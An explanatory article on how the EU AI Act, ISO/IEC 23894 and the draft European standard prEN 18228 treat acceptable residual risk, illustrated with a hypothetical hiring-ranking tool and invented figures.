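# ISO/IEC 23894 and the European AI risk management standard: how they treat residual risk

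## What the AI Act requires on residual risk, and what a harmonised standard does

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices and places its strictest other requirements on high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of these systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops such a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must reduce residual risk, the risk that remains once risk control measures are in place, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no number for that level and no scale for calculating one.

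Two documents bear on the judgement: ISO/IEC 23894:2023, which is international guidance on managing AI risk, and prEN 18228, a draft European standard on the same subject, written to support the Act. They differ in legal weight as well as content, for reasons found in Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, and Article 40, on standards.

### Article 9: the process and the risks that count

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, a consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, the provider must run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system, and must document, review and update it. The process has four steps:

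1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. It evaluates other risks that come to light in data from the system's use after release.
4. It adopts measures to deal with the risks.

A company might sell a tool for ranking job applicants. In ordinary use, the tool might rank women lower for reasons unrelated to the job. A foreseeable misuse would be for a recruiter to reject applicants based on their ranking without anyone reading their files. A year after release, monitoring data might show that the tool performs poorly for applicants with foreign degrees.

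The protected interests are health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (marked-up text of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). ISO 31000, the general standard behind ISO/IEC 23894, starts instead from an organisation's objectives. The Act gives no formula for combining probability and severity. A provider who multiplies them will treat a 1-in-10 chance of a harm scored at 1 as equal to a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm scored at 100, since both come to 0.1. A provider who uses a matrix in which grave harms always rank high will not treat the two risks as equal. Both methods fit the definition, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

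Risks to fundamental rights are even harder to estimate. Injuries are recorded in accident statistics, but an applicant whom the ranking tool unfairly ranked low may never find out. The European Commission cites hiring as a case where unfair disadvantage can be difficult to assess. Without a count of past harms, the provider has little to base a probability on, and there is no agreed unit for the severity of discrimination.

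Article 9(3) limits the Article to risks that the provider may reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The provider of the ranking tool therefore does not have to answer for, say, the general state of the labour market. On a literal reading, however, a risk that no provider could reasonably reduce also falls outside the Article, and so outside the test of acceptability, even though it may be a strong reason to keep a product off the market. The phrase "overall residual risk" in Article 9(5) supports the opposite reading, because an overall total should include the risks that cannot reasonably be reduced, but the text does not settle the matter.

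The wording on misuse is also inconsistent. The measures in the fourth step have to address the risks from the first step, which covers only intended use. But Article 9(5), on removing and reducing risks, refers to all the risks the provider identified and evaluated during the whole process, including those from misuse. A careful provider will probably follow the wider wording.

### Three kinds of measure and a double test

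Article 9(5) requires the provider, when choosing measures, to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the provider must also put mitigation and control measures in place for risks that it cannot eliminate. It must give deployers, the organisations that use the system, the information that Article 13 prescribes and, where appropriate, training. That information includes the known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

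For the ranking tool, design might mean retraining the model on better data or dropping an input that stands in for sex. Mitigation might be a control that stops the tool from sending rejections before a person has looked at the file. Information would cover the groups for whom the ranking is less accurate. Article 9(5) does not explicitly state that design comes first, but the order is clear because mitigation is for risks the provider cannot eliminate, and a warning in a manual is a poor substitute for a technically feasible repair. In choosing measures, the provider also has to consider how much knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, since a warning that a statistician would understand may not help a busy recruiter.

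The measures must ensure that the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk of the system are both acceptable. The Act does not define "hazard", which in product safety means a potential source of harm.

The provider has to consider the overall residual risk as well as the risk from each hazard. Suppose a system has ten independent hazards, and each leaves a 1% chance per year of serious harm. A provider with a limit of 2% per hazard would pass all ten, but the chance of at least one serious harm during the year would be $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. Real hazards are seldom independent, which makes the total harder to calculate. Measures can also work against each other. For example, closer human review of applications may prevent unfair rejections but expose personal data to more staff. Article 9(4) therefore requires providers to consider how the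 Act's requirements for high-risk systems interact, and to strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting them.

Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risk as far as technically feasible and, separately, to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider who has done everything technically feasible must not market the system if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A risk that looks tolerable from the start must still be reduced if a better design is feasible, and Article 9(5) does not mention cost.

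That silence was already disputed while the law was being negotiated. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable. The proposal required that "any" residual risk be judged acceptable, along with the overall residual risk. The article backed European Parliament amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations to the judgement, with more stakeholder involvement and more guidance from regulators. The final text only partly meets the objection. It replaces "any" residual risk with the "relevant" residual risk of each hazard. Reasonableness appears in Article 9(3), where it limits which risks count, but the sentence on acceptability mentions neither reasonableness nor cost.

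*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* tries to supply by interpretation what the drafters left out. It links acceptable residual risk to precaution, proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This is a plausible reading of "acceptable", and the phrase "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4) gives it some support. It fits less well with the duty to reduce risk by design, where the stated limit is technical feasibility. If a fix is feasible but ruinously expensive, an ALARP reading would excuse the provider from making it, while the wording of Article 9(5) seems not to.

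### Testing, and who does the judging

The Act does require numbers for testing. Before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already defined and that suit the intended purpose. The seller of the ranking tool might decide in advance that the rate at which qualified women miss the shortlist may exceed the rate for qualified men by at most two percentage points. Setting the threshold first prevents the provider from choosing one to fit the results. But the provider chooses the threshold, and setting one for performance does not settle whether a two-point gap, across all the people the tool will rank, is an acceptable amount of harm. Somebody has to make that judgement separately.

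Article 9 requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgement. The rules on conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements, mostly settle this. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses that do not depend on product law. In seven of its eight areas, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor). The provider takes responsibility for the result by signing the declaration of conformity. For most of Annex III, the company that wants to sell the system is therefore the first to decide whether its residual risk is acceptable, and an outside authority reviews that decision later, if at all.

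The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not help with that decision, because they address which systems count as high-risk, a question that comes before Article 9 applies.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements but left the wording of Articles 9 and 41 unchanged. It also added a subparagraph to Article 40(2), under which the Commission must now also request standards or similar documents that help companies comply jointly with the Act and with EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. Osborne Clarke found it unclear whether the new text replaces some or all of the old paragraph. The Official Journal uses the word "added", which should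 mean that the old text stands. Either way, Article 40(1), the source of the presumption of conformity, is unchanged.

Two other changes affect where Article 9 applies. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for AI in certain regulated products, where the product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The European Parliament and Council also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules instead.

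### From a request to a presumption of conformity

EU product law normally leaves words like "acceptable" open. Since 1985, as the European Ombudsman explains, legislators have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A single figure for acceptable risk in the Act would probably not have suited uses as different as exam scoring and surgery.

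ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write standards for use worldwide and publish their AI standards jointly. CEN and CENELEC are the corresponding European bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards.

A document from JTC 21 acquires legal effect under the Act in five steps:

1. The Commission makes a request. The current one, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, with risk management first on the list. The risk management standard has to cover every element of Article 9 and use the Act's definition of risk. Where applicable, the requested standards must also include "objectively verifiable criteria" for assessing compliance.
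2. CEN and CENELEC draft the standard. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, which later comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry; for prEN 18228, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 30 July 2026 as the closing date for comments. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft. Each standard needs an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover.
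3. The Commission assesses the finished standard against its request and against the Act.
4. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. It can attach a restriction to part of the standard.
5. Under Article 40(1), a high-risk AI system that conforms to the cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers.

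Publication by CEN and CENELEC completes only the second step. A standard can be published and widely used but still have no special status under the Act.

Ordinarily, a provider has to show that its system meets Article 9. The European Commission explains that once the provider follows a cited standard, the presumption shifts the burden to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity. Authorities can still rebut the presumption, and it applies only to what the standard covers. If a standard addressed the residual risk of each hazard but not the overall residual risk, the provider would have to prove without the presumption that the overall residual risk is acceptable.

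Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may demonstrate compliance with Article 9 in another way, at its own effort and risk. For the biometric systems listed in Annex III, a provider may assess its own system only if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must bring in a notified body.

If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows this when two conditions hold. First, the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, no suitable standard has been cited or is expected to be cited within a reasonable period. The standards are already late, so the second condition now matters more. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised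 standards. They are somewhat harder to ignore, because a provider who departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal any common specifications, or parts of them, that overlap with it.

The treatment of residual risk therefore depends largely on what the cited text contains. If it sets limits, providers can safely rely on them as the meaning of "acceptable". If it sets only a procedure for providers to choose their own limits, a provider who has followed it gets the presumption of conformity, and an authority that finds the chosen limit too generous will have to show why.

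## How ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI

ISO/IEC 23894 supplements an older standard, ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), and a reader needs both. ISO 31000 gives sixteen pages of advice on managing any kind of risk in any organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a good or bad deviation from what the organisation expects. A company that expects to sell 1,000 licences for its ranking tool faces a risk if it might sell 600, and equally if it might sell 1,500.

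ISO 31000 covers organisational risk management, which deals with uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act follows product-safety risk management, which deals with the harm a product may do to people. Under ISO 31000, harm to outsiders counts only if it affects one of the organisation's objectives. For example, the unfair rejection of an applicant counts as a risk for the seller of the ranking tool if fairness is one of the seller's aims, or if a lawsuit would reduce its profits.

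ISO 31000 has three parts:

- The principles are eight features of good risk management, such as involving stakeholders and using the best available information.
- The framework is what top management sets up so that risk management happens at all, including policies, responsibilities and resources.
- The process is the series of steps that staff follow for particular risks.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), to give ISO/IEC 23894 its full title, has the same three parts under the same clause numbers. Where ISO and IEC had something to add about AI, they added it. Elsewhere they simply refer the reader to ISO 31000. Three of the eight principles come with the remark that there is no specific guidance beyond the older text. The clause on the framework has twelve sub-clauses with text of their own, and eight of them consist of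 one sentence stating that the ISO 31000 guidance applies. (These are visible in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition, which reproduces the international text unchanged.)

ISO/IEC 23894 also adds a warning that some other standards, such as those on safety, use "risk" only for negative outcomes, and that this difference "can often cause confusion".

### The process, step by step

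The process starts with scope, context and criteria. Here ISO/IEC 23894 adds that the organisation should document where it develops or uses AI. It also adds external factors to consider, including laws on AI, and contracts whose guarantees a system might stop meeting because it continues to learn after delivery. If an AI system replaces an existing one, the organisation can compare the risks and benefits of the two. For the ranking tool, this would mean asking how fairly recruiters shortlisted people before they had it. Internal factors include the skills staff may lose as they come to rely on AI, and ready-made software libraries, which let developers build systems they do not fully understand.

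At this stage the organisation also sets its risk criteria, which it uses to judge how much a risk matters. ISO 31000 lets the organisation choose these criteria. ISO asks top management to decide how much and what type of risk the organisation may take, and to base the criteria on that.

Next comes risk assessment, which consists of identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification is the step that ISO/IEC 23894 expands most. It starts on page 11 and analysis does not start until page 14, whereas evaluation, treatment, monitoring and recording all start on pages 15 and 16. The US standards agency, NIST, has published a table matching the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 to its own AI Risk Management Framework, and the table gives the headings under identification. The organisation identifies:

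- its assets and their value;
- risk sources, which are things that can give rise to risk;
- potential events and outcomes;
- controls, which are measures that affect the risk;
- consequences.

For the ranking tool, the assets might include the seller's reputation and the applicants' personal data. A risk source might be training data from years when the client hired mostly men. The event would be the tool ranking a qualified woman too low, and the control would be a recruiter who reads her file anyway. If the control fails, she loses a chance at the job, and the seller may lose a client or face a claim.

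The section on risk analysis covers consequences and likelihood under separate headings. ISO 31000 allows likelihood to be expressed in words or numbers. This is useful for AI because, as ISO/IEC 23894 notes, historical information can be limited and expectations can change quickly, but two analysts may both write "unlikely" and mean quite different things. In evaluation, the organisation compares the results of the analysis with its criteria and decides whether the risk needs treatment.

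Monitoring and review continue throughout. The principles already include AI-specific advice on this. Developers should keep track of further uses of the systems they have built, and users can keep records of how they use them. Contracts and intellectual property may limit what a developer can find out about its customers' use. The risk management process should take those limits into account, so that the company knows what it cannot find out. Recording and reporting complete the process. Under ISO/IEC 23894, lessons from individual AI projects should also reach the higher levels of the organisation, since a fault in one hiring tool may be a reason to rethink a whole product line.

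### Effects on people outside the organisation

ISO/IEC 23894 covers risks to people outside the organisation more fully than ISO 31000 does. It refers to AI-related risks "to the organization, individuals and societies". Organisations that design, develop or deploy AI should examine how their systems interact with existing social patterns in ways that affect fairness, privacy, safety, employment and human rights, among other things. The seller of the ranking tool would therefore have reason to look into past discrimination in the occupations its clients are hiring for, as well as the tool's error rate.

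ISO/IEC 23894 also widens the guidance on consultation. An AI system may affect more people than the organisation first expected, including parts of society it had not considered. The standard suggests that stakeholders can help define fairness criteria, identify what counts as bias and say where a system needs human oversight. They can also point out people who are outliers in the data, such as applicants with unusual careers.

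This brings the guidance closer to the AI Act's concern with health, safety and fundamental rights. But after hearing stakeholders, the organisation still decides what to do with their views, and it may weigh an effect on applicants against its other objectives. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, published later, gives separate guidance on assessing how a system and its foreseeable applications affect individuals and societies, and explains how to fit such an assessment into an organisation's AI risk management.

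### The three annexes

The annexes are "informative", which in ISO's usage means they contain supporting material and no requirements. Annex A lists common objectives, and Annex B lists common risk sources. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* gives the main entries. The objectives include fairness, privacy, safety, security, robustness, accountability and environmental impact, along with more inward-looking ones such as AI expertise and maintainability.

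Annex A prompts companies to make fairness an objective but does not require it. The prompt matters because ISO 31000 defines risk by reference to objectives, so a company's choice of objectives determines what counts as a risk. Once a company makes fairness an objective, it has to assess unfair treatment of applicants as a risk, even if no applicant ever sues.

Annex B has seven headings. Three of them apply readily to the ranking tool:

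- Level of automation: a tool that rejects applicants by itself leaves less room to catch an error than one that only suggests an order.
- Complexity of the environment: a tool that works for one employer in one country may meet unfamiliar qualifications and career paths elsewhere.
- Risk sources related to machine learning: a system that learns from past hiring decisions may also learn the prejudice in them.

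The other headings are lack of transparency and explainability, system hardware, the system life cycle, and technology readiness (how mature the technology is).

Annex C gives an example of how the risk management process can align with an AI system's life cycle. A project's stage affects its scope and criteria. The seller of the ranking tool can still change the training data during design, but after release it may depend on reports from clients to discover problems.

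### Residual risk: what the organisation may decide to keep

ISO/IEC 23894's guidance on risk treatment builds on ISO 31000, which describes treatment as a loop. The organisation chooses a treatment option, plans it, carries it out and checks whether it has worked. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, treats the risk again.

So far this resembles Article 9 of the AI Act, but the range of options is wider. An organisation can avoid a risk by dropping the activity, remove its source, change its likelihood or consequences, or share it through contracts or insurance. It can retain the risk by informed decision, meaning that someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk does so knowingly. It can also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. For example, the seller of the ranking tool might enter a new country before it has good local data, because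 waiting would let a competitor enter first. ISO 31000 counts this as treatment, consistent with its definition of risk, which includes good effects.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. It avoids ISO 31000's broader term, "risk treatment", because that includes transferring or accepting a risk. Neither of these reduces harm. Suppose the ranking tool's seller takes out insurance against discrimination claims. Its possible financial loss falls, but applicants are just as likely to be ranked unfairly. The seller's residual risk has fallen if its only relevant objective is profit. If fairness is also an objective, the insurance has not reduced that part of the risk, and a conscientious risk manager would record it as still open.

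The organisation also decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. According to ISO/IEC, the governing body sets the organisation's objectives and overall risk appetite, and management identifies, assesses and treats the risks. ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary that also applies to ISO/IEC 23894, defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk that an organisation "is willing to pursue or retain". *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) quotes this definition and sets out a very different one for acceptable risk, as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A company's risk appetite may match those values, and a company that fears for its reputation has a motive to ensure that it does, but the definition of risk appetite does not require it.

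ISO/IEC 23894 also advises organisations to consider the entire system, with all its technologies and functions, and its impact on stakeholders and the environment. This is sound advice against examining each component alone, but it concerns the scope of the work and is not a separate test of overall residual risk like the one in Article 9(5).

### What the guidance leaves out, and what it is good for

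ISO/IEC 23894 makes recommendations, using "should" rather than "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ISO and IEC standards. Organisations can adapt the guidance to their own circumstances. Auditors cannot certify a company against it because it sets no requirements. A company seeking certification would turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work.

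The guidance also does not set a level of risk that every organisation must treat as unacceptable. Two companies with the same ranking tool and the same error rates could both follow the guidance carefully and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release it. Legal duties reduce this variation, because the guidance tells organisations to consider the laws that apply to them, including laws on AI. A provider in the EU could therefore write the requirements of Article 9 into its risk criteria, though it would still have to work out what "acceptable" means.

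The same openness lets many kinds of organisation use the guidance. It addresses those that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, so both the company that sells the ranking tool and the employer that buys it can follow it. A bank or hospital that already works with ISO 31000 can add AI to its existing risk process without building a second one, and its board can consider AI risks alongside all the others. The inventory may reveal systems that individual departments bought without telling the rest of the organisation. In the table by NIST, communication and consultation is the only part of the ISO/IEC process without a counterpart in the American framework, so a multinational company could do much of its risk work once and use it for both.

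A more technical complaint concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), China's national standards body called for a separate document on the subject. It argued that ISO/IEC 23894 contains no objectives or risk sources for generative AI, and that its risk analysis is too coarse, with too little on specific consequences and the factors that affect likelihood. The body had reason to stress these faults because it wanted a new document, but the entries that ANSI lists partly support the complaint. None of them names invented facts or harmful generated content, although broad entries such as safety and robustness could cover both. The proposal had a target publication date of January 2027.

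### Revisions under way

ISO is revising ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines*. The 2018 edition, which ISO confirmed in 2023, remains current, but a third edition will replace it. The comment period on the committee draft, ISO/CD 31000, has closed, and the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft dates that stage to 1 March 2026. The first edition of ISO/IEC 23894 is still current.

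ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 by year, and under its rule on dated references only the cited edition applies, so the new ISO 31000 will not automatically change the AI guidance. Until ISO and IEC update ISO/IEC 23894, organisations that follow it will keep using the 2018 definition of risk and the 2018 process, even if they have adopted the new edition elsewhere.

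## How the draft European standard handles residual risk and its acceptability

JTC 21's 71-page draft standard, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces its opening pages. The scope clause requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The seller of the ranking tool therefore has to decide and write down what result would be good enough.

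The scope also excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". A lawsuit or a lost client is a risk to the seller, so the draft does not cover it. ISO 31000 allows an organization to insure against such a risk or knowingly retain it, but neither reduces the risk that the draft covers. The draft covers damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only where it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

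### The definitions

Many of the draft's risk terms come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety provisions into standards. They include "residual risk" and "hazard", which the AI Act doesn't define and the draft uses in their usual product-safety sense. The draft's definition of harm keeps Guide 51's injury or damage to health and adds "interference with fundamental rights". The draft also keeps the Act's definition of risk, with notes explaining that the probability of harm includes people's exposure to a hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, and that severity need not be a number.

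The draft ties acceptable risk to "the current values of society" rather than to the provider's risk appetite. The provider still writes the criteria, so it needs some way to find out what those values are. The draft describes consultation as useful for taking different views into account when defining the criteria. A provider can consult the people affected or their "proxies", such as advocacy groups and ombudspersons.

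The provider also has to consider the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice, not experimental research. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes that practice as less mature for fundamental rights than for health and safety.

The draft is clearer than Article 9 on foreseeable misuse. The provider sets its criteria for the intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the overall residual risk must be acceptable for both.

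### The order of the clauses, and the medical-device model

The drafters worked from a model. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and its scope contains almost the same sentence about objective criteria and unspecified levels. The sequence of steps is also nearly the same:

| Step | ISO 14971:2019 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for setting criteria | 4.2 | 4.2.2 |
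| Risk acceptability criteria | in the plan, 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Risk analysis | 5 | 6 |
| Risk evaluation | 6 | 7 |
| Testing | no separate clause | 8 |
| Choice of controls | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Implementation and verification | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Residual risk evaluation | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Benefit-risk analysis | 7.4 | no separate heading |
| Risks arising from controls | 7.5 | no separate heading |
| Completeness of risk control | 7.6 | 9.4 |
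| Overall residual risk | 8 | 10 |
| Review | 9 | 11 |
| Activities after release | 10 | 12 |

The draft has a separate clause for acceptability criteria, with one process for residual risk (4.4.2) and another for overall residual risk (4.4.3). In *AI Risk Management* (2026), the edition from the German standards institute DIN, that clause starts on page 23 and the next on page 27. The sections on residual risk evaluation, completeness and overall residual risk all start on page 47. Most of the work on acceptability therefore comes early, which is sensible because comparing a result with a precise criterion does not take long. The heading of 4.4.2 includes updating the criteria. A provider will need to do that as evidence and social values change, but it could be tempted to relax a limit that its product has just failed to meet.

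Risk analysis starts with the system's intended purpose and misuse, then moves to hazards and estimates of risk. A separate clause covers testing, including tests in real-world conditions, in line with the Act's requirement to choose metrics and thresholds beforehand. Clause 9.1 arranges the controls in a hierarchy. Clause 12 covers collecting, reviewing and acting on information before and after release. Complaints from rejected applicants could lead the provider to reconsider a judgement it made before it had any customers.

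The most interesting difference from ISO 14971 is that the draft has no benefit-risk heading. Under ISO 14971, if a residual risk fails the manufacturer's criteria and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence on whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. If they do, the manufacturer can proceed with the device. The manufacturer also weighs the overall residual risk against those benefits. The draft may deal with benefits in another clause, but it does not list benefit-risk analysis as a step.

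Caution is justified here because the ranking tool differs from an operation, where the patient who accepts the risk usually stands to gain. The employer saves time by using the tool, while the applicant bears the risk of unfair rejection. Some applicants may gain from a faster or fairer process, but they are not necessarily the ones the tool wrongly rejects.

An earlier version of prEN 18228 was more specific about checking risks to rights. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the companion draft on quality management, quotes that version's definition of verification, which included a note listing possible methods: consulting the people affected or their representatives, testing controls in real conditions, using independent experts and consulting the bodies that enforce fundamental rights. These methods were optional, and the May 2026 definition no longer has the note, though the draft still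 has a separate clause on real-world testing.

### A hiring example with invented numbers

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs through the ranking tool in a year, and 1,000 of them have foreign degrees. The tool misreads many of these degrees and would wrongly reject 200 qualified applicants. Retraining it on better data cuts the number to 60. Recruiters then read the files of rejected applicants and reinstate half of the 60. The residual risk from this hazard is 30 wrongful rejections, or 0.3% of all applicants.

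The recruiters' success rate needs evidence. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed people who work with high-risk AI and found that many providers rely on human oversight, although overseers may trust the system too much or miss its mistakes. If the recruiters rescued nobody, the figure would be 0.6%.

A further set of training data would cost €40,000 a year and prevent 20 of the remaining 30 wrongful rejections. Each wrongful rejection costs the seller an average of €500 in claims and lost business, so the seller would save €10,000. If it considered only its own losses, it would not add the data and would accept the 30 rejections.

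The legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) wanted room for cost–benefit analysis. The answer may change if that analysis includes the applicants' losses. The new data is then worth buying if each wrongful rejection costs the applicant at least €1,500, because 20 × (€500 + €1,500) = €40,000. Article 9(5) is stricter still, because its test is technical feasibility.

Now suppose the seller has set a limit of 0.5% for each hazard and 0.6% overall. Two other hazards, one involving career breaks and the other unusual CV layouts, also leave 30 wrongful rejections each. Each of the three hazards passes, at 0.3%. If no applicant is counted twice, together they affect 90 people, or 0.9%, and the system fails the overall limit. It would pass only if the three groups overlapped enough to contain at most 60 different people.

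Buying the extra data would reduce the total to 70, which is still too many. The seller would have to improve something else or give the tool a smaller role. Amazon did the latter with a recruitment tool that had favoured men and reportedly marked down CVs containing the word "women's". MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues (2024) recount in *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks* that the company tried to correct the tool, then abandoned it as a primary means of recruitment and used it only for suggestions.

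Even a numerical limit is ambiguous unless it specifies which group and which event it covers. The 30 wrongly rejected people with foreign degrees are 0.3% of all applicants but 3% of applicants with foreign degrees, so a limit averaged over everyone can hide a much higher risk to a small group. A given applicant has a 0.3% chance of wrongful rejection through this hazard, while the chance that the tool wrongly rejects at least one person during the year is close to 100%. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on which of these a provider measures.

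They also point out that a provider who treats "none observed" as "zero probability" has a reason to collect little data. If the seller checked 300 randomly chosen files and found no wrongful rejections, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would still be about 1%, twice the limit for a single hazard. The seller would need to check about 600 files without finding a wrongful rejection to bring that bound down to 0.5%. The draft has an annex on objective evidence for establishing the criteria, and evidence matters just as much for showing that a system meets them.

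*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for providers of LLM recruitment tools, including how they define acceptable residual risk and why they consider each hazard's residual risk and the overall residual risk acceptable. Saying that the risk is below a limit would be a poor answer unless the provider could also explain the limit.

### When is an interference with a right acceptable?

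Wrongful rejections can be counted, but the draft's definition of harm also covers interference with a fundamental right, even when it causes no detriment. The draft describes such interference as an "impairment of the protection provided". One of its examples is covert surveillance, which can interfere with a person's privacy even if she never learns of it.

Hiring provides similar cases. MacLaren and colleagues describe a Finnish product that assessed applicants' personalities from their private emails and social media posts. If a tool reads an applicant's emails without her consent, it interferes with her privacy even if she gets the job. This interference happens every time the tool works as designed, so limiting the failure rate would not prevent it.

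The draft distinguishes between absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, and qualified rights, which the law allows interference with under certain conditions. The prohibition of torture is the usual example of an absolute right, and privacy of a qualified one. A provider can examine whether an interference with a qualified right meets the legal conditions before considering how often it happens, but there is no lawful interference with an absolute right to accept. Yet MacLaren and colleagues concede that risks to fundamental rights cannot be eliminated completely, and a criterion of zero probability would rule out almost any product that could conceivably interfere with an absolute right.

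The most workable reading probably separates interference by design from interference by accident. A provider could treat any system that infringes an absolute right in normal use as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. For accidents, it could require controls on every known route to the harm and refuse to release the system while a credible route remained open. The provider would still have to judge which routes are credible, but it would avoid declaring that, say, one case of degrading treatment per million users is acceptable.

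Annex C of the draft, which is only informative, addresses these problems. Its headings cover who bears legal obligations to respect rights; the scope, strength and character of a right's protection; and how to establish criteria for interferences. Section C.3.2 deals with "assessing the extent of an interference", which suggests a graded judgement instead of a single permitted rate.

Gasiola and colleagues propose a method that would fit. Providers and regulators could rank interferences with rights by severity, without assigning them a monetary value, and consider severity before probability. This prevents a very low probability from offsetting a very grave harm. Where an interference affects the recognised core of a right, they argue, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. In other cases they allow the two to be balanced. They developed the method mainly to assign systems to risk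 classes, so a provider would have to adapt it for residual risk.

In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a standards forum, Prinzie notes a lack of methods for defining acceptable residual risks to fundamental rights. She adds that a system's benefits typically cannot compensate for an infringement, such as wrongly refusing a student a place on a course. If she is right, a benefit-risk step copied from medical devices would do harm here, because it could make an infringement count as acceptable when the system's benefits are large enough.

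The drafters have little precedent. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, observe that harmonised standards and the CE mark (the EU's product conformity mark) had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights.

### Should providers write their own pass mark?

An obvious objection to the draft is that providers can set lenient limits for themselves. In the hiring example, an overall limit of 1% would have turned a failure into a pass without helping any applicant. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for cases like this, where a provider picks the interpretation or method that gives the result it wants.

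Ignorance may be a bigger problem than bad faith. A provider is unlikely to set a criterion for a right it has not considered. According to FRA, providers are generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many overlook other rights. For example, providers of systems that assess children's reading often fail to consider the right to education.

There is also little public scrutiny before release. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares the AI Act to rules against money laundering, under which companies manage risk in their own systems and supervisors check the files. Environmental impact assessment, by contrast, requires a decision in public before a project goes ahead.

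Critics disagree about who should make the choice instead. In *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, asked lawmakers to settle more of it by better defining the legal and political elements of risk management in Article 9. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, who have taken part in the work on AI standards, would have the Commission set politically contested standards, as common specifications. They argue that well-resourced companies can shape the present process to suit their commercial interests, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Gornet, in a thesis on AI regulation, argues that standards bodies keep their texts general out of caution, to avoid hard normative choices.

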